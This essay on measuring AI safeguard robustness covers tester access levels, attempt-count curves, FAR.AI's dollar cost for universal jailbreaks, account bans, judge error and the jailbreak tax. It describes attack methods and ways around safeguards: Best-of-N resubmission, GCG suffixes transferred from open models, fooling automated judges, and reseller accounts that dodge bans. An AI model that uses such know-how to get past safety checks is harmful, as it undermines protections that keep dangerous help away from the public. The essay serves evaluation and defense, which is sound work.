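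Some private organizations now get access similar to that given to governments. OpenAI let four private red-teaming organizations test GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning and see classifier labels in real time, through a connection that otherwise behaved like the product. In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

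Even testers with generous access may not get to test the version customers will use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

### Why give testers more than attackers have

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. The principle makes sense for AI safeguards because parts of their designs are often public already. MELON's developers published their method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes a fast classifier that picks out messages on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. It also describes another classifier, used on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, that monitors the model's activations. Attackers can learn more by probing the system, and employees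 who know the rest may leave or talk.

Testers also have less time than attackers, who are far more numerous and can keep trying for as long as the model is available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, and even the most generous specifies only more than 20 business days. That proposal covers tests of what models can do, not tests of safeguards, but safeguard testers have deadlines too.

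Extra information can make up for some of this. Suppose classifier scores let a team do in one week what would take it ten weeks with an ordinary account. Four weeks of testing would then match 40 weeks of attacks by a similar team without the scores. The factor of ten is invented, and the real one surely varies between defenses, but even a much smaller factor would help a team with a month to work.

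The developer also learns about weaknesses sooner and can fix more of them before release. Anthropic says its documentation helped testers concentrate on promising areas. After the institutes found one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A change that large is easier to make before customers depend on the system.

There is a more general reason too. An attacker with extra information can always ignore it. Let $R_{\text{outsider}}(D)$ and $R_{\text{insider}}(D)$ be the best success rates against defense $D$ that attackers could achieve with ordinary and generous access, given equal skill and time. Then:

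$$R_{\text{outsider}}(D) \leq R_{\text{insider}}(D)$$

A safeguard faces a harder test when attackers have generous access. If skilled insiders fail to break it, equally skilled outsiders should fail too. Failure by outsiders is weaker evidence, because insiders might still succeed, and so might outsiders after a leak.

### Whether this exaggerates the risk

The inequality also supports the main objection to giving attackers generous access. Outsiders may be unable to break a safeguard that insiders can break, so a test with insiders may overstate the risk to a closed system.

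OpenAI says that real attackers wouldn't have the non-public tools, design details or exemption from bans that AISI had in its 2025 tests, and that malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to discover. Toward the end of the most intensive testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that its monitoring would detect malicious users who did this and eventually lead to a ban.

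The objection is a good reason not to use the testers' speed to estimate an outsider's. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. But AISI's team could read the exact policy and the monitoring model's reasoning. A person with an ordinary account might need much longer or give up. A company that gave the same priority to every finding from testers with inside information could also spend its time on weaknesses that outsiders would rarely discover, while leaving easier ones open.

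The argument about bans is less convincing. Because OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, the test couldn't show how soon the company would have stopped a real attacker. A real attacker might also spread attempts over many accounts so that no single one looks very suspicious.

The flags OpenAI describes came from developing the jailbreak. Someone who buys or copies a finished one may trigger few flags or none, so bans can make jailbreaks harder to invent without doing much to stop people from using them. The inventor may also have advantages that users lack, such as a leaked document or many accounts.

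White-box access is a realistic condition for testing open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has access to its internals and can make unlimited attempts in private.

### Reporting results at several levels

Developers can test with both realistic and generous access and report the results separately, as the MELON experiment did on a small scale. The 76% is a better guide to an attacker who doesn't know the design, and the 95% to one who does. The difference shows how much of the protection would disappear if the design leaked. A company that finds a large difference needs to guard its documents and prepare for a leak. If the difference is small, secrecy adds little, and the company can share the design with more testers.

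*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each including the access in the levels below it. Companies would choose a level based on the model's risks. According to the paper, AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal protections could deal with most of what remains. If that is right, fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse testers moderate extra access. Similar labels would also suit safeguard tests if they separately recorded the attacker's knowledge, access to model internals, and feedback.

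The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which attackers they want to stop and what they assume about those attackers. A developer could then match each test result to one of them. A test with an ordinary account would represent a novice working alone, and a test with the design documents would represent a skilled group that might obtain them. The institute also accepts that developers needn't share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved. A public summary could describe what the testers knew and saw, and how well they did, without revealing the documents.

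Testing at several levels of access costs more. People who have read the safeguard's design can't forget it, so a developer needs to use separate teams or run the low-access test first. A single team would also do better on the later test because of practice, while a difference in skill between separate teams could look like an effect of access.

An easier check is to try a jailbreak that insiders developed from an ordinary account with every safeguard switched on, including bans. This would show whether a finished jailbreak works in normal service, but not how long an outsider would take to invent it. OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 gives no separate time for testers without the extra access, so readers cannot tell how much of AISI's speed came from the access and how much from its skill.

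## How many attempts and how much money the attacker gets

An attacker with little access can partly make up for it by trying more often. A success rate therefore means little unless testers also report how many attempts the attacker made and how much they cost.

### How success grows with attempts

The formula for a crowd's pooled result also works for one person who keeps trying. If each of $k$ independent attempts has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance after ten attempts and a 63% chance after 100. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 1% chance of success, a developer would have to reduce $p$ to about 0.01%.

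Real attempts aren't independent. If a model refuses because it recognizes the subject of a request, it may refuse 100 rewordings for the same reason, and the formula will overstate the attacker's chances. If the attacker learns from each refusal, $p$ rises with successive attempts and the formula will understate his chances.

Targets also differ in difficulty, which a single success rate doesn't show. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article about the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. This would happen if every target had a 6.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, or if half the targets broke on the first attempt and the other half never did. After 100 attempts, the success rate would be 99.9% in the first case and still 50% in the second.

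Most sets of targets fall in between. Suppose half the targets break on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. The average is about 5%, and with that average the formula predicts that 99% of targets will break within 100 attempts. The real figure is 55%, because nearly all the easy targets break but less than a tenth of the hard ones do. After 1,000 attempts it is 82%. The curve rises quickly and then flattens because most of the remaining targets are hard.

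*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a paper from 2024, measured such curves for up to 10,000 attempts per request. Its attack makes random superficial changes to a harmful request and resubmits it until the model complies. It learns nothing from the refusals. With 10,000 attempts, it succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers found that a power law fitted the results well:

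$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. If $b$ is 0.3 and half the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 84% will have succeeded after 10,000. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, almost all of them would have succeeded by then. A mixture of easy and very hard requests can produce the slower rise.

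A curve like this lets testers estimate what a patient attacker would achieve without making all the attempts. But the estimate holds only for the same attack on the same system, and these models are now old. An attacker who learns from refusals could do better than the curve predicts. If the company closes an attacker's account after 50 attempts, that attacker would not reach the success rates predicted for larger numbers of attempts.

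### What counts as one attempt

An attempt can be a single message or a long conversation, and the text can be new or already known to work. Zou's team built a benchmark from the successful attacks in its contest. On that benchmark, one query was enough in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The steep rise is unsurprising because the testers used texts that had already beaten some model, and a beginner would achieve much less with ten attempts.

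Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models for the technology company Cisco with single messages and with multi-turn conversations. The models ranked differently under the two methods, so a company that chose a model on its single-message results could pick one that does worse in multi-turn conversations.

Gray Swan, a startup that also runs red-teaming contests, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports results on 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker scores 54 models by the "chance of a break within one attempt", using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. On chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2% on biological misuse.

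These are low rates for one attempt, but few attackers would stop after one. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would grow to 76% over 100 attempts, and a 5.7% chance to nearly 100%. If the 5.7% came from a few requests that the model always answers, more attempts wouldn't raise it. The one-attempt score doesn't show which case applies. iAfrica, a news site, reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker's success rate is evidently higher than the one-attempt score.

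Gray Swan measures prompt injection by whether any of 15 attacks on an agent succeeds. According to iAfrica, attackers' success rates ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's 2.3% is a better result than the same score on a one-attempt test, because the attacker had 15 chances.

### Counting computation instead of queries

Two attacks that each use ten queries can differ greatly in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They borrow the idea from the work factor in computer security, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. For a model with $N$ parameters (the numbers it learned in training) processing $L$ tokens, they estimate the operations as:

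$$C \approx 2NL$$

Some researchers count the computation used by the target, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge. A backward pass, which gradient attacks need, counts as about two forward passes. They plot the attack success rate against average computation to find how much is needed to reach a 50% success rate.

The team compared three attacks on small open models, using harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The first attack picked at random from eight known templates. The second, PAIR, has a language model rewrite its own attempts. The third, GCG, is a gradient search. The table gives HarmBench results for the final version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. One teraFLOP is a trillion operations.

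| Attack | Success rate with ten queries | Computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 90% | 25.7 teraFLOPs |
| PAIR | 79% | 72.4 teraFLOPs |
| GCG | 54% | 503.6 teraFLOPs |

GCG took about 20 times as much computation as the templates to reach the same success rate, a difference that counting queries would miss. On a single model, the computation needed varied by up to five times between kinds of harm. Safety training didn't consistently increase it. Breaking Qwen3-4B with PAIR took 44.8 teraFLOPs for a safety-trained version and 31.3 for the ordinary one, but GCG reached a 50% success rate only against the safety-trained version.

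Measuring an attack by its computation can overstate how much harder a larger model is to jailbreak. Breaking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation, regardless of how hard the model is to jailbreak. This accounts for most of the twentyfold increase. Someone attacking a commercial service also pays the company's price per query, or nothing if the service is free, rather than paying for the computation directly.

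The limit of ten queries also favors the templates. GCG normally runs for hundreds of steps, so a ten-step run is a poor measure of what it can do. Ehghaghi and colleagues report an infinite cost when an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps.

The study does show one way for an attacker to save money. GCG needs a model's weights, but an attacker who lacks the target's weights can run it on an open model and try the result on the target. This worked 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Most of the search then takes place on the attacker's own computer, where no company can see it or charge for it. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, says he thinks this method has become less effective against commercial models because companies' training methods have grown further apart.

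### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the companies' paid interfaces in June and July 2026.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. The team rewrote most of the public attacks because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

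A program drew 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques they had used successfully before. The team tried them on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical questions that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half openly stated a harmful aim.

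Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Those that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI calls a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain.

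| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found (random search) | Expected cost of finding the first one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
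| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The attempts formula fits this search better than most because the program drew its combinations at random. About 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini, so an attacker would have an even chance of finding one after about 11 draws for Grok and 38 for Gemini. Expertise raised the success rate considerably, with 77% of the red-teamer's combinations working on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The red-teamer hadn't designed them for either model, so someone who did might have found more.

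Grok and Gemini were weak in some areas, but no combination worked on either of them in biology. Gleave says this is because companies began with biology and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. An attacker looking for help with explosives could choose Grok or Gemini, but one interested in pathogens would gain nothing by switching to them, at least with these attacks.

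### What the dollar figures include

FAR.AI's figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain the team tested. That is wrong, because the technical report counts attacks that work in just one domain and lists none for Grok in biology.

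An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the second measure estimates the cost of finding the first. Timm and colleagues imagine someone who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on enough requests (103 in all) to be confident that they are reliable. Roughly, the estimate is:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}$$

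Suppose a query costs 10 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 queries to check each combination and 95 more if it passes, an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$. He tries 50 combinations and spends $87.50. If he ran all 103 queries on every combination, he would spend $515. FAR.AI also raises the estimate if the successful combinations are close copies of each other, because they give an attacker fewer separate ways in than different tricks would.

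The average cost per jailbreak can differ greatly from the expected cost of finding the first one. For Grok in the cyber domain, the two were $24 and $206. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models did not, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular price.

Neither measure includes the work of collecting the techniques and building the toolkit, or the red-teamer's pay. FAR.AI says its figures aren't a market price and assume an attacker who already has its tools. A newcomer would have to spend time building similar tools, while someone who finds a finished jailbreak on a forum might pay nothing.

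### Why $14,000 is only a lower bound

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimates the cost of finding one with the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of the pool that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try more than 333 combinations on average. FAR.AI converts this to a cost of $14,200. The rule is better justified here than with most fixed jailbreak sets, because the combinations are drawn at random from a defined pool.

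The figure is a bound on the average cost. A lucky attacker could find a working combination for much less. Even if the true average were exactly $14,200, he would have almost a 10% chance of success after spending a tenth of that. The pool might also contain no universal jailbreak, in which case he could spend any amount without finding one.

The $14,200 figure is better treated as the limit of what the test could measure than as a price for any one model. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, though the formula uses each model's own price per query. It is also the same whether or not the attacker does the quick first check. By the formula, an attacker who skips the check should pay up to 13 times as much when nearly every combination fails, so the bound for one who does the check could be much lower. The test also can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder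 to break, or whether either is better protected than Grok in biology.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to this kind of search. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had broken the model's safeguards against cyber misuse in about six hours that spring. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference. Gleave himself says that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

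### Between a static and an adaptive test

Timm and colleagues describe their attacks as static. They left out methods that search for an attack by repeatedly querying the target, saying these would cost too much to run on so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

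Still, the test differs from an ordinary static set. The program can draw a new sample from more than 100 million combinations, so a developer can't pass just by blocking the 1,500 that FAR.AI used. The team also responds to the target over the three stages by spending more queries on whatever has worked so far. But unlike the four-step loop of an automated attacker, FAR.AI's method only scores and selects attacks, and never uses the results to write a new one. If a combination works on three of eight requests, the team discards it, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to improve it.

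The result is a cheap way to find badly defended models, which is what FAR.AI wants from its minimum standard. This method can't establish how well the best models are defended.

### Account bans and rate limits

The price of queries is only part of what an attacker pays if the company closes suspicious accounts. Let $c$ be the price of an attempt, $q$ the chance that it leads to a ban, $B$ the cost of a new account and $p$ the chance of success. If these stay the same throughout, the expected cost of the first success is:

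$$\frac{c + qB}{p}$$

Banning an account does very little unless losing it costs the attacker money. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one in 20 leads to a ban and one in 500 succeeds. If new accounts are free, the attacker can expect to spend $50 to get one success. If they cost $5 each, he can expect to spend $175. If he instead loses a $100 deposit with every ban, he can expect to spend $2,550.

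Accounts are often cheap. Gleave points out that Anthropic has moved to block users in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account from a reseller. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make replacing accounts expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are. The deposit would also put off some legitimate users, particularly poorer ones.

Rate limits slow the attacker down. If a service allows each account 100 messages a day, 500 attempts take five days on one account but only one day on five accounts. A rate limit is therefore weak if accounts are cheap.

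There is a good case for including account bans in a test, because they are part of the deployed system and a real attacker would face them. FAR.AI's announcement describes an attacker who moves from model to model as being in a race, since each failure gives security staff another chance to notice him. But if testers lose their accounts, they will have less time to look for weaknesses in the filters, and the developer may learn only that its ban system works on people who don't try to avoid it.

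The best compromise is probably to let testers continue and record every ban they would have received. Clymer and colleagues do this, and increase a red-teamer's total time by the time needed to replace each account. Anyone can then recalculate the cost for different account prices or for no bans. Testers should also report the cost of using a finished jailbreak separately, since bans add little to it. Counting bans is unnecessary for open-weight models, because nobody can ban a person from a model on their own computer.

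### Should the attacker have an unlimited budget?

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers as much computing power as they need and ask only whether a defense can be broken. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have finite budgets and want a return on what they spend. They think defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers and don't need to aim for perfect robustness.

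The attempts formula supports part of this objection. If $p$ is above zero, an attacker with unlimited independent attempts will eventually succeed. A test without a budget would therefore give the same result for a safeguard with a $p$ of one in ten and one with a $p$ of one in a million, even though the second is far more useful. FAR.AI's comparison would also lose most of its value if it showed only whether somebody could eventually break each model.

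However, Ehghaghi and colleagues go too far when they call incomplete accounting of costs the core issue behind misleadingly good results. The defenses that Nasr's team broke weren't expensive to break. For example, when the informed search beat MELON on the Llama agent, it typically needed no more queries than it did without the defense. MELON's developers had overestimated it because they hadn't tried the right attack, and adding up the costs more carefully wouldn't make it look any better.

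The main weakness of cost-based measures is that a failed attack doesn't show how much a successful one would cost. When testers break a safeguard for $58, they know that the cheapest attack costs no more than that, given their tools. When they spend $14,000 without success, they learn only that one method is expensive, and a better method might cost $100. Cryptographers have the same problem in principle, but they can calculate how long it takes to try every key, and each additional bit in the key doubles that time. Nobody can do a similar calculation for refusal training or a classifier.

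Testers may also have less time and money than the people they imitate. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, while the cost of computing for good tests keeps rising. Giving testers a lot of computation per day is one way to make up for this, which is a reason not to limit them to what a typical misuser could afford.

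Nasr's standard is therefore the better one for a new defense, because a researcher who claims robustness should want to know about any attack that works. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how many attempts and how much money an attack takes, preferably from a curve plotting success against both for the strongest attacks its testers could find. The novice that Clymer and colleagues have in mind has less than $30,000, so he might be able to afford even $14,200. The company also has to consider that attackers might share the cost, since 100 people splitting $14,200 equally for the same universal jailbreak would each pay $142.

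## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

Every success rate and price for a jailbreak depends on how testers decide which attacks worked. This is easy for an image classifier, where an attack works if the label is wrong. A language model can answer in full, leave out the hard part, answer incorrectly, or answer a different question, and testers have to decide which of these count. A large test produces thousands of answers, so testers usually leave the decision to a judge, which is either a language model or a trained classifier.

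### What counts as success

Timm and colleagues gave FAR.AI's labelers detailed rules. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it gave specific, usable guidance on what the attacker had asked for. If the attacker asked for a program to knock a website offline and got instructions for a page that steals passwords, the labelers recorded a failed attack, even though the answer was harmful. They also ignored how an answer began, because a model can apologize and then give the harmful guidance, or begin with "Sure" and never give it.

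Simple judges look for such phrases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. A rule-based judge from the study that introduced GCG had a false positive rate of 23%, and a small trained classifier missed 74% of real jailbreaks. A 2024 paper introduced a more careful automatic grader, StrongREJECT. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), that paper showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but its answer contained little of use.

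Researchers still use different standards for judging success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote wouldn't run. FAR.AI wanted enough technical detail for an expert to check the answer, but didn't have experts check it.

### How often judges are wrong

Gao tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labeled. The table gives each judge's precision (the share of the answers it flags that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers it flags). The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the attack success rate each judge would produce for these answers. The human labels give a rate of about 45%.

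| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The lower three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger model would probably do better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set of answers to validate it.

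FAR.AI used a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. The team then compared the results with human labels for 600 answers.

| Model under attack | Failed attacks that the judge counted as successes | Successful attacks that the judge missed |
|---|---|---|
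| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No successes in sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No successes in sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%; 95% interval 16.8% to 34.8%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%; 95% interval 17.2% to 30.1%) |

The judge may have missed an even larger share of jailbreaks in the full test. For Gemini and Grok, the team sampled equal numbers of answers that the judge had accepted and rejected. If the judge rejected most answers in the full test, the jailbreaks it missed would be a larger share of all jailbreaks there than in the sample. The team also rechecked only the answers on which the judge and the first labeler disagreed, and found that the judge had been right on 16 of its 74 apparent misses. Any mistakes that the judge and the labeler shared would have remained.

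Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect their ranking of models, since the error rates are similar for Gemini and Grok. The errors could still affect comparisons between subjects. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be counted as succeeding on about 48, fewer than the 54 (75%) that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. This may be part of the reason FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. But the judge can't have made such a finding impossible, because it accepted ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3, and it probably misses vague answers more often than detailed ones.

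### How judge error distorts a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the test will report:

$$\text{ASR} = t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

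Suppose $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 2%, close to FAR.AI's overall figures. If attacks on a weak model succeed 50% of the time, the reported success rate will be $0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.5$, or 39%. If attacks on a strong model succeed 1% of the time, the reported rate will be $0.76 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99$, or about 2.7%. The same judge therefore makes the weak model look safer than it is and the strong one look nearly three times as vulnerable as it is. If the developer of the strong model then cut the true rate to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only to 2.1%, so the tenfold improvement would be easy to overlook. FAR.AI's sample for GPT-5.5 is a real example, in which the judge would have reported a 2% success rate although people found no successes.

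Testers who know $t$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

For the weak model this gives $(0.39 - 0.02)/(0.76 - 0.02)$, or 50%. Gao and Schwinn's team instead multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. This simpler correction removes the false successes but doesn't restore the missed ones, so here it would give 38%.

Both corrections fail if the judge's error rates differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if $t$ and $f$ were 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. Similarly, two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely for compliance. Testers therefore need to check the judge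 separately on each model and each kind of attack.

### Attacks that fool the judge

For an automated attacker, fooling an automatic rater may be easier than getting past the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues warn that these raters are also machine learning models, so adversarial examples work on them. When the team attacked RPO and Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning, part of the attacker's score came from the HarmBench classifier. The attacker could have learned to elicit harmless answers that the classifier labeled harmful, which is one reason the team checked every successful attack by hand. Even AgentDojo's checks, which look at what an agent did, sometimes gave the wrong result in the team's contest, and human judges decided the appeals.

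An attacker can benefit from a judge's errors just by making many attempts, even if it learns nothing from them. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a success. After 1,000 attempts at a request, there is a 63% chance that the judge has recorded at least one success. After 10,000 attempts, a false success is almost certain, and the attack will appear to work on nearly every request.

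Schwinn and colleagues tested judges against 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited disproportionately from false successes. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. However, the team labeled only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The coin-flip result therefore applies to contested answers. Judges would do much better on a typical mixture of answers, but the contested ones determine a success rate.

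Judges can also miss harmful answers. Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged. This changed 39% to 88% of the verdicts from the three general-purpose models, but only 0.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier. A gradient attack using the classifier's weights changed 21 of 30 verdicts. The refusal sentence also misled a human annotator twice. Such mistakes make a model look safer in tests than it is. A deployed system may use a similar classifier to screen the model's replies, in which case the same mistakes let harmful replies reach the attacker.

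A simple precaution is to have people read the answers that a search reports as successes, or at least to use a second judge that played no part in the search. This is much less work than reading every answer, but it won't find the successes that the first judge missed.

### Comparing success rates from different papers

Even with a perfect judge, two papers can use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation used the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

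The team then sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 requests, using no jailbreak but turning up the randomness, and recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge. Researchers who allow many attempts should therefore compare a new attack with repeating the unaltered request.

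Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests isn't evidence of a weak safeguard. Chance also affects success rates. *The Great Pretender* (2026) emphasizes that both the model's answers and the judge's verdicts can vary between runs.

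### Whether the answers are any use

A jailbroken model may try to help but answer badly. Checking this directly would mean grading instructions for a weapon. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as math and biology, and then jailbroke the models. They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All the jailbreaks they tested on math got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

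The jailbreak tax can make an attack's success rate misleading. If an attack gets answers to 90% of questions and 30% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets a correct answer 27% of the time. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are correct.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost very little accuracy under nearly all the attacks when it used its maximum thinking effort. Losses tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and a preliminary test on agents also found substantial losses. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack, got past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss. Zhu and colleagues conclude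 that developers shouldn't rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. They tested only one company's models, but the advice is still sensible, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage to the answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safeguard that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of 0%, so testers also need to report how often the safeguard they are testing refuses harmless requests under the same settings as in the attack test. For example, the result of Anthropic's first bounty program means little unless readers also know that the prototype had a high refusal rate.

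Defenses can also keep agents from finishing ordinary tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the Gemini agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defense, 59% with Model Armor and 58% with MELON. False alarms can also make a defense look more secure than it is. Protect AI's detector sometimes mistook the secret that the attacker was trying to steal for an attack and removed it. Nasr's team excluded those tasks from its results for the detector.

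An overall refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group of users, such as biologists. If one message in 1,000 is a legitimate biology question, and a filter refuses 20% of these and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is only 0.02%. Testers should report separate refusal rates for ordinary traffic and for harmless requests close to the forbidden subject, like those in FORTRESS.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

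A jailbreak counts as a success whether it works for one minor task or removes every restriction. A June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed why the difference matters. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to a narrow cyber use, led the US government to intervene. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the incident made the model temporarily unavailable.

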